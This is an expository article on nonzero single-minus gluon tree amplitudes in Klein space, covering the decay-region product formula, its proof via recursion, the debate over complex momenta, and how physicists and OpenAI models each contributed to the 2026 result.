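**Weinberg's soft theorem.** When the energy of the last gluon goes to zero, the amplitude must reduce to the one without that gluon:

A₁₂…ₙ → ½ ( sign of [n−1, n] + sign of [n, 1] ) × A₁₂…ₙ₋₁.

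At the first point of the table, we can shrink ω₄ from 1 towards zero without any bracket changing sign, so A₁₂₃₄ stays at 1. Since A₁₂₃ = −1, the theorem also gives ½(−1 − 1) × A₁₂₃ = 1.

The other four conditions relate amplitudes with the same number of gluons, and they would still hold if every amplitude were zero or doubled. The soft theorem fixes the overall size of the amplitudes. Because the three-gluon amplitude is nonzero, the soft theorem also forces the four-gluon amplitude to be nonzero when [34] and [41] have the same sign and the energy of gluon 4 is low enough.

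However, this is not independent evidence for the iε prescription. The usual soft factor is a difference of two fractions whose principal values cancel in the half-collinear regime. The half-sum of signs comes from the delta terms, so leaving out the iε would give zero on both sides.

Guevara proves that a few of these conditions determine the stripped amplitude everywhere. It is the only function that is constant in each chamber, jumps at the walls by the right products, obeys reflection and the soft theorem, and has the right value for three gluons. The jump rules also imply U(1) decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations.

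## What is the formula for one gluon decaying into many, and why is it true?

The formula for the stripped amplitude has 8 terms for five gluons and 32 for six. If one gluon comes in and all the others go out, those terms combine into a single product. Guevara and colleagues give this product for any number of gluons and derive it from the recursion.

### The decay region

The decay region R1 consists of the half-collinear momenta for which there is some frame with

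ω₁ < 0 and ω₂, …, ωₙ > 0.

The definition needs the words "some frame" because the sign of ω depends on the frame in Klein space. Lorentz transformations there include all rotations of the plane that contains the arrows. Half a turn reverses every arrow, so one gluon decaying into four becomes four gluons merging into one. A smaller rotation can change the sign of only some ω's.

R1 is the same in every frame. It requires only that some straight line through the origin separate λ̃₁ from all the other arrows. Lorentz transformations act on the arrows as linear maps, which take lines through the origin to lines through the origin, so they preserve this separation. Only arrows 2 to n need to be checked, because if they all lie on one side of a line, so does their sum, and λ̃₁, which is minus that sum, lies on the other side.

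### The product

In R1 the stripped amplitude is

A₁₂…ₙ = 1/2ⁿ⁻² × (product over m = 2, …, n−1 of) ( sg(m|m+1) + sg(1|2…m) ).

Each of the n−2 factors is a sum of two signs, so half of it is −1, 0 or 1. For four to six gluons the formula gives

- A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg₂₃ + sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ + sg₄₁)
- A₁₂₃₄₅ = ⅛ (sg₂₃ + sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ + sg(1|23))(sg₄₅ + sg₅₁)
- A₁₂₃₄₅₆ = 1/16 (sg₂₃ + sg₁₂)(sg₃₄ + sg(1|23))(sg₄₅ + sg(1|234))(sg₅₆ + sg₆₁).

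The last factor looks slightly different because momentum conservation turns [1|2…n−1] into [n1]. GPT‑5.2 Pro conjectured the general formula from small cases like these, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it.

Some copies of the preprint have sg₄₅ + sg₅₄ as the last factor for five gluons. This can't be right, because sg₅₄ = −sg₄₅, which would make every five-gluon amplitude in R1 zero. The authors' LaTeX, which appears in a ChatGPT transcript published by OpenAI (2026), has sg₅₁ instead of sg₅₄. It also has the correct formulas for [ij] and for the polarization vectors of the plus gluons, so the misprints in those two formulas, mentioned earlier, are probably errors in converted copies too.

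The product depends on far fewer brackets than the general amplitude. With ten gluons, it contains 16, while the general amplitude can depend on 120.

### A drawing and an example

The formula has a geometric meaning. Arrows 2 to n, drawn head to tail in a frame where their ω's are positive, form a path that always moves to the right. The arrow of gluon 1 runs straight from the end of the path back to its start. The path has n−2 joints, one for each factor in the product.

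- sg(m|m+1) is +1 if the path bends downwards at the joint between arrows m and m+1, and −1 if it bends upwards.
- sg(1|2…m) is +1 if that joint is above the line, and −1 if it is below.

A factor is therefore nonzero only if the path bends towards the line at that joint, so the amplitude is zero unless the path does this at every joint. When it does, the amplitude is +1 if an even number of joints are below the line and −1 if an odd number are.

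For a five-gluon example, take

λ̃₂ = (1, 0), λ̃₃ = (1, 6), λ̃₄ = (1, 1), λ̃₅ = (1, 3), λ̃₁ = (−4, −10).

The brackets in the product are

| Joint | [m, m+1] | [1\|2…m] | Half the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | −6 | −10 | −1 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| 4 and 5 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

and the amplitude is (−1) × 1 × (−1) = 1. The eight-term formula agrees. Six of its terms are +1 and two are −1, which gives 4/4 = 1.

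In the drawing, the path starts at the origin, has joints at (1, 0), (2, 6) and (3, 7), and ends at (4, 10). The line of gluon 1 has slope 2.5, so the first joint is 2.5 below it, the second is 1 above it and the third is 0.5 below it. The path bends up at the first joint, down at the second and up at the third.

The colour order determines the order of the arrows in the path. The table keeps the same five arrows and moves gluon 1 through every position among the others, which is the same as cyclically permuting arrows 2 to 5.

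| z̃ along the path | Heights of the joints relative to the line | Bends | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 1, 3 | −2.5, 1, −0.5 | up, down, up | +1 |
| 6, 1, 3, 0 | 3.5, 2, 2.5 | down, up, down | 0 |
| 1, 3, 0, 6 | −1.5, −1, −3.5 | up, down, up | 0 |
| 3, 0, 6, 1 | 0.5, −2, 1.5 | down, up, down | −1 |

The four amplitudes add up to zero, as U(1) decoupling requires.

The amplitude depends on the gluons' energies as well as their directions. If ω₃ in the example decreases from 1 while the other plus gluons stay the same, the joint between arrows 3 and 4 reaches the line at ω₃ = ½. Below that value the joint is under the line but the path still bends downwards there, so the amplitude is 0. This agrees with the soft theorem, whose factor for gluon 3 is ½(sg₂₃ + sg₃₄) = ½(−1 + 1) = 0.

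### Why V vanishes

The proof starts from the recursion, where the vertex factor V is nonzero only if all the ratios Rⱼ are negative. For a list of outgoing gluons, we draw the arrows as a path and connect its two ends with a straight line. Rⱼ is positive if the path bends towards this line at joint j and negative if it bends away. So V is nonzero only if the path bends away from the line at every joint.

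This is impossible in R1. If part of the path is above the line, then at the joint farthest above it, the path stops rising relative to the line and starts falling, so it bends towards the line. If part of the path is below the line, the same argument applies with up and down swapped. V is therefore zero for any list of two or more outgoing gluons.

The argument works only if all the ω's in the list are positive. Otherwise the path could double back, rising and then falling while turning anticlockwise, and the ratio at the joint farthest from the line might not be positive.

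Guevara and colleagues prove the same thing with algebra. They cite a weighted-variance identity but do not write it out. It is

sum over cuts of Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_R − z̃_L)(z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ) = Ω × (sum over gluons of) ωₐ (z̃ₐ − z̄)².

Each cut falls between two neighbouring gluons, j and j+1. Ω_L and Ω_R are the sums of ω to the left and right of the cut, and z̃_L and z̃_R are the ω-weighted averages of z̃ on those sides. Ω and z̄ are the corresponding sum and average for the whole list.

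To derive the identity, we measure every z̃ from z̄, so that the sum of ωₐz̃ₐ over the whole list is zero. Then Ω_L Ω_R (z̃_R − z̃_L) is −Ω times the sum of ωₐz̃ₐ to the left of the cut. When we sum over the cuts, each z̃ₐ is multiplied by Ω times the left-hand sum after gluon a minus the left-hand sum before it. That difference is ωₐz̃ₐ, which gives the right-hand side.

In the five-gluon example, the three cuts of (2, 3, 4, 5) contribute 60, 20 and 4, for a total of 84. The right-hand side is 4 × (6.25 + 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25), which is also 84.

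The right-hand side is positive unless all the z̃'s are equal, so at least one cut must contribute a positive amount. Each ratio Rⱼ has the same sign as its cut's contribution, so at least one ratio is positive and V is zero. Guevara and colleagues interpret this as a causality condition.

### From the recursion to the product

The preamplitude of a list of three or more gluons is a sum of terms that each contain a V. The blocks in these terms contain only outgoing gluons, so each block has a positive total ω and acts as a single outgoing gluon. Every V is therefore zero, and every preamplitude is zero except those of single gluons, which are 1.

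There are 2ⁿ⁻² ways to cut the list (2, …, n) into blocks, or 256 for ten gluons. Only the cut that separates all the gluons contributes, and the recursion reduces to

A₁₂…ₙ = V̄ for the list (2, …, n).

We set aside gluon 1 because its negative ω could make some preamplitudes nonzero if it were in the list. The amplitude is cyclic, so setting aside another gluon would give the same amplitude.

What remains is to write V̄ as a product of sums. By definition, each cut contributes sg(m|m+1) if the ratio of [2…m|m+1…n] to [m, m+1] is positive, and zero otherwise. Momentum conservation says that the arrows m+1 to n add up to −λ̃₁ minus the arrows 2 to m, so

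[2…m|m+1…n] = [1|2…m].

The contribution is therefore sg(m|m+1) if sg(m|m+1) and sg(1|2…m) agree, and zero if they differ. This equals half the sum of the two signs, and multiplying the contributions gives the formula. This last step holds for any half-collinear momenta, so R1 is needed only to make the V's vanish.

### How eight terms become three factors

We can also start from the explicit five-gluon formula and see how its terms combine. For the list (2, 3, 4), V is

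¼ (sg₂₃ − sg(2|34)) (sg₃₄ − sg(23|4)).

Setting this to zero and multiplying out gives

sg₂₃ sg(23|4) + sg₃₄ sg(2|34) − sg(2|34) sg(23|4) = sg₂₃ sg₃₄.

Three of the eight terms are sg₅₁ times the left-hand side, so they combine into sg₂₃ sg₃₄ sg₅₁. For the list (3, 4, 5), V contains sg(3|45) and sg(34|5), which momentum conservation turns into sg(12|3) and sg(12|34). Setting that V to zero gives

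sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg(12|34) + sg₁₂ sg₄₅ sg(12|3) = sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₄₅ + sg₁₂ sg(12|3) sg(12|34).

The last of these terms then combines with two others by the Schouten identity:

sg₁₂ sg(12|3) sg(12|34) + sg₄₅ sg₅₁ sg(12|34) − sg₄₅ sg(1|23) sg(12|3) = sg₁₂ sg₅₁ sg(1|23).

This leaves four terms:

A₁₂₃₄₅ = ¼ [ sg₁₂ sg₃₄ sg₄₅ + sg₂₃ sg₄₅ sg(1|23) + sg₂₃ sg₃₄ sg₅₁ + sg₁₂ sg₅₁ sg(1|23) ].

Expanding the three-factor product gives these four terms and four more. Because V is also zero for the whole list (2, 3, 4, 5), the other four terms have the same sum as these four. One eighth of the sum of all eight terms therefore equals one quarter of the sum of these four.

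### Outside the decay region

In R1, gluon 1 has the negative ω. Cyclic symmetry extends the formula to the regions R2, …, Rn, in each of which a different gluon has the negative ω. With four gluons, these regions cover everything except borderline cases. When the four arrows are sorted by direction, the angles between neighbouring arrows add up to 360°, so either the first two angles or the last two add up to more than 180°. Removing the arrow between those two angles leaves the other three on one side of a line.

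This no longer works with five gluons. In the five-pointed star of the previous section, no two adjacent angles add up to more than about 153°, so the star is outside all five regions. The product would be 0 for the star, but the amplitude is 2.

For momenta like these, the preprint gives only the recursion and its explicit solutions up to six gluons. The recursion can be written as a sum over trees, as Guevara and colleagues do for gravitons, but the number of terms still grows rapidly.

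Guevara later found a different formula that holds for all half-collinear momenta away from the walls. It uses the closed polygon formed by all n arrows, which generally crosses itself. At a crossing, one can cut both strands and reconnect them so that the arrows still follow one another, which can split the polygon into two. The formula is

A₁₂…ₙ = (−1)^ℓ × sum over sets of cuts of (−1)^(number of cuts) × c(Q₁) × c(Q₂) × ⋯,

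where ℓ is the number of left turns in the original polygon and Q₁, Q₂, … are the pieces. The sum includes the uncut polygon. Every cut must increase the number of pieces by one, and each piece must turn only left or only right.

To find the integer c(Q), Guevara turns each piece into a knot, using a fixed rule to choose which strand passes over the other at each crossing. The integer is one coefficient of the knot's HOMFLY-PT polynomial, a two-variable expression that does not change when the knot is deformed. For a piece with no crossings, c(Q) is 1.

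In R1, the only crossings are those where the path of outgoing gluons crosses the line of gluon 1. A set of cuts contributes only if it includes all of these crossings, so there is at most one term. The pieces lie above or below the line, and each turns in a single direction if the path bends towards the line at all of its joints, which is the same condition as in the product formula. For the star, only the uncut polygon contributes, and the coefficient for its knot gives the value 2.

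In his main proof, Guevara shows that this sum changes by the right amount at every wall. He leaves unproved the case where three edges pass through a common point, but checks it by computer for up to nine gluons. In a note added to the second version, he outlines another proof, which starts from the Berends–Giele recursion and which he has formalized in the proof checker Lean.

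## Does the textbook statement still hold?

Textbooks give the tree amplitude for one minus gluon and three or more plus gluons as zero, usually with no condition on the momenta. This is correct only for some kinds of momenta.

| Momenta | Single-minus tree amplitude, four or more gluons |
|---|---|
| Generic, real or complex | Zero |
| Real, in Minkowski space | Zero, even for exactly parallel gluons |
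| Real, in Klein space, half-collinear | Nonzero in many chambers |
| Complex, half-collinear | Disputed |

By the supersymmetric argument, the single-minus amplitude vanishes whenever at least one angle bracket is nonzero, so the zero is not limited to generic momenta. A textbook could correct its statement by adding "unless every angle bracket is zero". For the mirror-image amplitude, with one plus gluon and the rest minus, the exception would be when every square bracket is zero.

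### Minkowski space

Exactly parallel gluons in Minkowski space also have zero angle brackets, so we should check that they don't also produce a delta function. *MHV graviton amplitudes at and near tree zeros in maximal supergravity* (2026) notes that, unlike half-collinear gluons in Klein space, these parallel gluons have zero square brackets as well.

The four-gluon calculation shows what this changes. Its key expression was

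δ(ax + by) × (a/y + b/x),

where x = ⟨12⟩, y = ⟨23⟩, and a and b are sums of square brackets. Suppose we make x and y smaller by a factor of k. In Klein space a and b stay fixed, so the delta function and the fractions each grow by k, and the whole expression grows by k². That is exactly how δ(x)δ(y) grows, which is why such a term can appear.

In Minkowski space x and y are complex, so together they contain four real numbers, and a delta function that sets them all to zero would grow by k⁴. But a and b now shrink along with x and y. The fractions stay the same size and ax + by shrinks by k², so the whole expression grows only by k², which is too slow for a delta function. The area of any peak at x = y = 0 goes to zero as the peak narrows, so the amplitude is zero for parallel gluons as well.

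Collider predictions therefore don't change, and code that relies on the single-minus zero doesn't need correcting. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, jakubkrys, a former amplitudes researcher, recalls using the zero extensively during a PhD, both in code and by hand.

In its announcement, OpenAI described the result as an interaction that many physicists expected not to occur but that "can in fact arise under specific conditions". Those conditions include a second time direction or complex momenta, so no experiment can meet them, though readers could easily take the announcement to be about gluons in an accelerator.

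### Rational parts and delta terms

With the standard iε prescription, the unconditional statement is false in Klein space. In their paper on the supersymmetric amplitudes, Brandhuber and colleagues split a tree amplitude into two parts to show which part of the statement still holds. The rational part is the ratio of polynomials in the brackets that physicists normally quote, which they obtain by ignoring the iε. The distributional part consists of delta functions. For single-minus amplitudes with four or more gluons, the rational part is zero, so the distributional part is the entire amplitude.

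Other amplitudes have delta terms too, though physicists usually leave them out. Guevara and colleagues write the MHV amplitude with the iε included, which replaces each 1/⟨k, k+1⟩ in the Parke–Taylor formula by

1 / (⟨k, k+1⟩ + iε sg(k|k+1)).

Take five gluons, with gluons 1 and 2 negative. Where ⟨34⟩ vanishes and the other brackets do not, the amplitude contains the familiar pole 1/⟨34⟩ and also, apart from an overall factor of i, the term

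−(i/2) sg₃₄ δ(⟨34⟩) × ⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨45⟩⟨51⟩).

This term is easy to overlook, because the pole beside it is visible at generic momenta and the delta function is not.

Brandhuber and colleagues say that every tree amplitude in Klein space, MHV amplitudes included, acquires such terms in the half-collinear regime. That seems too broad for four gluons. In the earlier example, the brackets ⟨12⟩, ⟨23⟩, ⟨34⟩ and ⟨41⟩ were −2s, 5s, −4s and s. If gluons 1 and 2 are negative, the Parke–Taylor ratio is

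⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩) = 16s⁴ / 40s⁴ = 0.4

for every nonzero s. Adding the iε only makes each factor in the denominator larger in magnitude, so the ratio never exceeds 0.4 in size and has no spike at s = 0. The numerator cancels all four poles. The general point still holds for larger MHV amplitudes, which have delta terms wherever a single bracket between suitable neighbours vanishes.

### Why BCFW recursion misses them

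Since 2005, physicists have often computed tree amplitudes with BCFW recursion, named after Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo, Bo Feng and Edward Witten. The method uses an amplitude's poles to reconstruct it from smaller amplitudes, without individual Feynman diagrams (Mazzucchelli 2026, *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes*).

1. Choose two gluons i and j and a complex number w. Replace λᵢ by λᵢ + wλⱼ, and λ̃ⱼ by λ̃ⱼ − wλ̃ᵢ. Both gluons stay massless and their total momentum doesn't change.
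2. The amplitude is now a function of w. It has poles at isolated values of w, where the momentum of some internal line becomes massless.
3. At each pole, the amplitude splits into a product of two smaller amplitudes.
4. If the amplitude goes to zero for large w, the poles determine it completely. Setting w = 0 gives the original amplitude.

At generic momenta, this method gives zero for single-minus amplitudes. The internal line adds one minus gluon, so the two smaller amplitudes have two minus gluons between them. A smaller amplitude with no minus gluons is zero, so their product can be nonzero only if each has one. Each must then have exactly three gluons, which is possible only when the original amplitude has four. Even then, all the angle brackets in each smaller amplitude must vanish, and generic momenta don't allow that.

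In the half-collinear regime, the method fails at the second step. Every λ is a multiple of the same spinor, and adding wλⱼ to λᵢ doesn't change this. Every internal line is therefore massless for every value of w, so there are no isolated poles to use. Brandhuber and colleagues add that BCFW recursion discards the iε from the start, so it omits the delta terms of every amplitude, not just the single-minus ones.

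### The dispute over complex momenta

Guevara and colleagues say in their abstract that the nonzero amplitudes exist "in Klein space or for complexified momenta". In a footnote, they say more cautiously that they "believe" single-minus amplitudes also exist for complex momenta and that it would be interesting to understand the continuation. Serrani and Skvortsov also include complex Minkowski momenta in their abstract.

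The claim is certainly true in one sense. We obtained Klein space by making p_y imaginary, so real momenta in Klein space are also complex momenta in Minkowski space. The disagreement is about half-collinear momenta that no change of frame can make real. In a frame where all the λ's are equal, these are the ones whose square brackets have complex ratios. The formulas in both papers contain the signs of square brackets, and a complex number has no sign, so the formulas as written don't apply to these momenta.

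Brandhuber and colleagues argue that the textbook statement "holds literally" for complex momenta. Physicists treat tree amplitudes of complex momenta as meromorphic functions, which are smooth except at poles, and ignore the iε. A meromorphic function that is zero at generic momenta is zero everywhere. Delta functions arise only when one restricts the momenta to a real slice, such as Klein space, and asks how to integrate across a pole.

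The four-gluon example makes this argument concrete. With the iε included, the sum of the two diagrams was

1/(s + iε/2) − 1/(s − iε/5).

For complex s, this function has two poles, one just below the real line at s = −iε/2 and one just above it at s = iε/5. Their coefficients, called residues, are +1 and −1 respectively. An integral along the real line passes between the poles and gives −2πi however small ε is, but a path that passes both poles on the same side gives zero. As ε goes to zero at a fixed complex s, the poles merge and cancel, so the function goes to zero.

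For the colour order 1, 3, 2, 4, both poles were above the real line, and the integral was zero. So the nonzero value depends on the integration path running between two poles whose residues cancel. The real values of s and the iε determine that path in Klein space, but for complex momenta it must be chosen separately.

Later in the same paper, Brandhuber and colleagues consider a possible complex version. It uses holomorphic delta functions, which pick out the value of a function at zero, as ordinary ones do, but scale differently:

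- for a real delta function, δ(kx) = δ(x)/|k|
- for a holomorphic one, δ(kz) = δ(z)/k.

Holomorphic delta functions remove the source of the signs. In the Klein-space calculation, a × δ(ax) gave a factor of a/|a|, the sign of a, but with holomorphic delta functions the same step gives a/a = 1. Brandhuber and colleagues conclude that the stripped amplitude then has a single value, −1, 0 or +1, throughout the half-collinear regime. They don't say which value it takes for each number of gluons, and they list the complex counterpart of the stripped amplitude as an open question.

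A constant value also makes sense because the chambers are no longer separate when the brackets are complex. In Klein space, the walls between chambers are where a square bracket vanishes. A complex bracket can go from positive to negative by moving around zero in the complex plane, without crossing a wall. A stripped amplitude that changes only at walls must then be the same everywhere. But for four gluons in Klein space it takes the values −1, 0 and +1, which no single constant can reproduce.

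For four gluons, the photon relation suggests that the constant is zero. It requires

A₁₂₃₄ + A₁₃₄₂ + A₁₄₂₃ = 0,

and the three orderings differ only by a cyclic relabelling of the three plus gluons. If the stripped amplitude is a constant c, all three terms are equal, so 3c = 0. The residues of +1 and −1 in the example cancel in the same way. In that case the holomorphic version would agree with the meromorphic one, and the textbook zero would hold for four complex gluons.

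This doesn't rule out some other definition. To support the belief of Guevara and colleagues, someone would have to define an amplitude for complex half-collinear momenta, including the path of integration, and show that it gives the known values in every chamber of Klein space. Brandhuber and colleagues suggest looking for a more refined choice of real integration contours, with the chambers as a starting point. A proof that no consistent choice exists would refute the belief. So far, the calculations support the abstract's claim for Klein space, but not for complex momenta in general.

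### Does a set of measure zero matter?

Half-collinear momenta for n gluons satisfy n − 3 conditions beyond momentum conservation. For four or more gluons, they have measure zero among all the allowed momenta, so a randomly chosen configuration has zero probability of being half-collinear. This might suggest that the amplitude at half-collinear momenta makes no difference.

This would be right for an ordinary function, but a delta function does affect integrals. A calculation in Klein space that integrates over the momenta could therefore give the wrong answer if it leaves out the delta terms.

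Brandhuber and colleagues accept that the amplitudes do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the quantities that colliders measure, but argue that they still matter. They note that three-gluon amplitudes also vanish for real Minkowski momenta, yet BCFW recursion builds all the larger tree amplitudes from them. They also argue that any account of the theory's symmetries is incomplete if it considers only the rational parts.

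The three-gluon comparison shows that an amplitude can be useful without being directly observable, but not that the larger single-minus amplitudes are useful in the same way. BCFW recursion requires the three-gluon amplitudes because they appear at the poles of ordinary amplitudes. It produces the correct rational part of every gluon tree amplitude without any contribution from single-minus amplitudes with four or more gluons. Guevara and colleagues say that the structural role of these amplitudes "remains to be understood".

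### How surprising is the exception?

Some physicists objected more to how the result was presented than to the result itself. In a comment on 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), Vasily Sotnikov writes that people who work with helicity amplitudes should hardly be surprised. He argues that these amplitudes need not vanish once the two kinds of bracket are independent, for essentially the same reason that the three-gluon amplitude exists. He considers the closed formula new and interesting, but objects to the message that everyone had been wrong for decades.

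The blog's author, Matt von Hippel, replies that physicists could have guessed the loophole, but he suspects few had thought it through. This fits the account of jakubkrys, who recalls knowing the result, understanding the proof and having no reason to question it.

Von Hippel also asks how close the connection to three gluons is, since the new amplitudes need more than independent brackets. It is close but incomplete. In both cases, all the angle brackets must vanish. With three gluons, momentum conservation forces this whenever the square brackets are nonzero, so the amplitude can be an ordinary ratio of brackets. With four or more, the angle brackets all vanish only under extra conditions, and a ratio of polynomials cannot be nonzero only where those conditions hold. The amplitude therefore needs delta functions, and with them a choice of iε. Someone who knew only that the brackets could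 be independent would have been right to suspect an exception, but would still have had to work out whether any of these amplitudes were nonzero.

### How papers now state the zero

Papers from 2026 differ in how carefully they state the result. Serrani and Skvortsov correctly say that tree amplitudes in self-dual theories vanish "for generic kinematics". Brandhuber and colleagues are also correct that single-minus amplitudes vanish identically in Lorentzian signature (Minkowski space).

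Miller keeps the traditional entry, "0 (except 3-pt)", in a table of amplitudes and corrects it only in a footnote. The rest of the introduction doesn't reflect the correction, since Miller still says there that self-dual Yang–Mills theory has only one class of nonzero amplitudes, the one-loop all-plus amplitudes. That is true of the rational parts, apart from the three-gluon amplitude.

*Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (2026) states without any condition that the corresponding graviton amplitudes vanish. It obtains amplitudes of opposite helicity by complex conjugation, which is valid for real Minkowski momenta, so omitting the condition causes no error there. However, it also describes this vanishing as a direct consequence of angular momentum conservation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because loop diagrams also conserve angular momentum,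 yet the one-loop all-plus graviton amplitudes that Miller reviews are not zero.

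## What was known before 2026, and what did the physicists and the AI models each add?

Edward Witten derived the half-collinear condition for single-minus amplitudes in 2003, but he took it as a reason they must vanish. Guevara, Skinner and Strominger later suspected that they do not. In early 2026, two AI models found and proved the product formula for the decay region, equation (39) in the preprint.

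### Gluons as points in twistor space

Twistor space, which Roger Penrose introduced in the 1960s, gives another way to label massless particles. Witten keeps each gluon's λ and uses a Fourier transform to replace its λ̃ with a new two-component variable μ. Multiplying λ and μ by the same number gives the same point, so their four components describe a three-dimensional space. Each gluon in a scattering process becomes a point in this space.

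Witten proposed that a tree amplitude with q minus-helicity gluons is nonzero only if all the points lie on a curve of degree q − 1.

| Minus gluons | Degree | Where the points lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | No such curve exists |
| 1 | 0 | All at a single point |
| 2 | 1 | On a straight line |
| 3 | 2 | On a curve of degree two, such as an ellipse |

The case of two minus gluons follows directly from the Parke–Taylor formula, which contains only angle brackets. The λ̃ spinors therefore appear only in the delta function for momentum conservation, which one can write as an integral over points x in spacetime. After the Fourier transform, each x contributes only if

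μᵢ + xλᵢ = 0 for every gluon i.

For a fixed x, these equations describe a straight line in twistor space, and all the gluons must be on it.

Witten could not calculate the Fourier transform directly for amplitudes with more minus gluons, so he turned the condition on the points into differential equations for the original amplitude. He checked by hand and by computer that the five- and six-gluon amplitudes satisfy these equations, but called the analysis tentative.

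### Witten's argument for one minus gluon

If all the points coincide, then all the λ's are proportional, as Witten himself concluded. This is the half-collinear condition. He noted that pᵢ·pⱼ is then zero for every pair of gluons, and argued that this is impossible for a nontrivial amplitude with four or more gluons, because such amplitudes depend on these products. He concluded that the single-minus amplitudes vanish.

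The last step fails because a gluon amplitude can depend on more than the products pᵢ·pⱼ. Earlier in the same paper, Witten explains that the amplitude is a function of the spinors λ and λ̃, and the λ̃'s can still differ in the half-collinear regime.

For the gluons to lie at a single point in twistor space, their μ's must also coincide. Witten tried to confirm this for three gluons by calculating the Fourier transform, but could not, and wrote that he did not really know why. The signs in the 2026 formulas offer an explanation. In Klein space, the three-gluon amplitude is the sign of a square bracket times delta functions. The μ's would coincide exactly only if that sign were a polynomial in the λ̃'s, because only polynomials have Fourier transforms concentrated at a point. It is not, so the λ's coincide but the μ's spread out. The same is true of larger stripped amplitudes that jump between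 chambers.

In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues credit Witten with noting that single-minus tree amplitudes are supported at a point in twistor space. They do not mention that he used this to argue that the amplitudes are zero.

### A formula that started at degree one

A few months after Witten's paper, Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich, in *On the Tree-Level S-Matrix of Yang-Mills Theory* (2004), studied a formula based on his proposal. They believed that it contained every tree amplitude of Yang–Mills theory. For a curve of degree d, it requires solving the equations

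λᵢ = ξᵢ (a₀ + a₁σᵢ + … + a_d σᵢᵈ) for every gluon i

sum over gluons of ξᵢ σᵢᵏ λ̃ᵢ = 0 for k = 0, 1, …, d.

The two-component coefficients a₀ to a_d describe the curve, σᵢ is the position of gluon i along it, and ξᵢ is a scale factor. Each solution contributes one term to the amplitude.

The formula covers degrees from 1 to n − 3, which means at least two minus and two plus gluons. Roiban and colleagues confirmed that it gives the correct six-gluon amplitudes. They also checked its behaviour when a gluon has low energy, when two gluons become parallel and when plus and minus are exchanged. They did not calculate the degree-zero case.

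If we set d = 0 anyway, the equations become

λᵢ = ξᵢ a₀ and sum over gluons of ξᵢ λ̃ᵢ = 0,

which describe the half-collinear regime exactly. The delta functions also come out right. There are 2n + 2 conditions, of which n + 1 determine the ξ's and a₀. The other n + 1 restrict the momenta, and the general formula of Guevara and colleagues has the same number of delta functions.

The value of the amplitude is harder to compute. At degree zero, the positions σᵢ drop out of the equations that would otherwise determine them. A symmetry of the formula fixes three of them, but one still has to integrate over the other n − 3. For four gluons, this leaves the integral of 1/σ over all real σ. Its principal value is zero, but other ways of treating the singularity at σ = 0 give other answers. The four-gluon amplitude depends on the iε prescription for a similar reason.

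Roiban and colleagues worked in Klein space, which does not rule out these amplitudes. But they assumed that the poles of a tree amplitude uniquely determine it, and single-minus amplitudes with four or more gluons have no poles.

### How the 2026 result came about

By early 2026, Guevara, Skinner and Strominger thought that single-minus amplitudes could be nonzero, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Guevara had found a very complicated expression for them, but the group could not simplify it. They had tried ChatGPT in spring 2025, and Strominger recalls that "it just fumbled".

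Alex Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, joined OpenAI in October 2025 and invited Strominger to visit and bring a difficult problem. Strominger chose one that the group had been unable to solve but understood well enough to state clearly. Lupsasca expected the model to fail and hoped to learn from its mistakes.

OpenAI describes what happened next in its announcement of 13 February 2026:

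1. The human authors calculated the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand.
2. GPT‑5.2 Pro, which was publicly available, simplified these expressions. It then noticed a pattern and conjectured the formula for any number of gluons.
3. An internal model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it.
4. The authors checked that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion and the soft theorem.

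The Harvard Gazette reports that the group spent a week checking the solution's calculations by hand and writing the paper. Kevin Weil, the vice president who leads OpenAI's science programme, joined the four physicists as an author. The preprint credits the models with the conjecture and the proof but does not list them as authors.

Simplifying the amplitudes was probably harder than making the conjecture that followed. Once the amplitudes for three to six gluons are written as products, each has one more factor than the last, and the pattern is fairly easy to see. jakubkrys points out that a computer algebra system would not find these products automatically, because someone has to decide which identities to use and in what order. He compares this work to a large part of what a PhD student does.

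He was more impressed by the proof, and estimates that he would have had less than a 5% chance of finding it without strong help. The proof combines ideas from several areas of theoretical physics, though the published version is short.

OpenAI calls this a "formal proof", which in mathematics often means a proof checked by computer. The preprint contains an ordinary written proof and does not mention a proof checker. Readers can follow the proof without knowing how the model found it, so they do not have to trust the model to accept the formula.

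### What the public record leaves open

OpenAI has not released the prompts or transcripts for the gluon work, as jakubkrys notes, so we know the main steps but not how much guidance the models received.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Deriving the half-collinear condition for one minus gluon | Witten, in 2003 |
| Suspecting that the amplitudes are nonzero | Guevara, Skinner and Strominger |
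| Finding the loophole in the textbook argument | Almost certainly the physicists |
| Calculating the cases up to six gluons | The physicists |
| Choosing the decay region | Unclear, possibly with help from GPT‑5.2 Pro |
| Simplifying the cases and conjecturing the formula | GPT‑5.2 Pro |
| Proving the formula | An internal OpenAI model |
| Checking the result | The physicists |

The most important unknown is who chose the decay region. The simple products are correct only there, so whoever restricted the momenta to this region made the simplification possible. The announcement does not say who did. According to jakubkrys, GPT‑5.2 Pro helped to identify the region, but he could not tell how without the transcript.

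The internal model's starting point is also unclear. The published proof begins with the recursion for the stripped amplitude, which already contains the vertex factor V. If the model received this recursion in its prompt, it had to show that V vanishes and work out the remaining term. If it started from the Feynman rules, it also had to derive the recursion, and that derivation takes up most of the preprint's appendices. The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and we can't infer from the 12-hour running time which one the model did.

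The preprint describes the AI as "a new internal OpenAI model", while the announcement calls it a scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2. Scaffolding is software that organises a model's work, for example by letting it continue through many rounds. If the announcement is right, some of the credit belongs to the scaffolding rather than to a more capable model.

Strominger attributes the change since spring 2025 to better models. That is plausible, but the comparison was not controlled, since the physicists may also have stated the problem more clearly the second time. He says that without AI, the group might have found a trick the next day or never.

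### Did AI discover that the textbooks were wrong?

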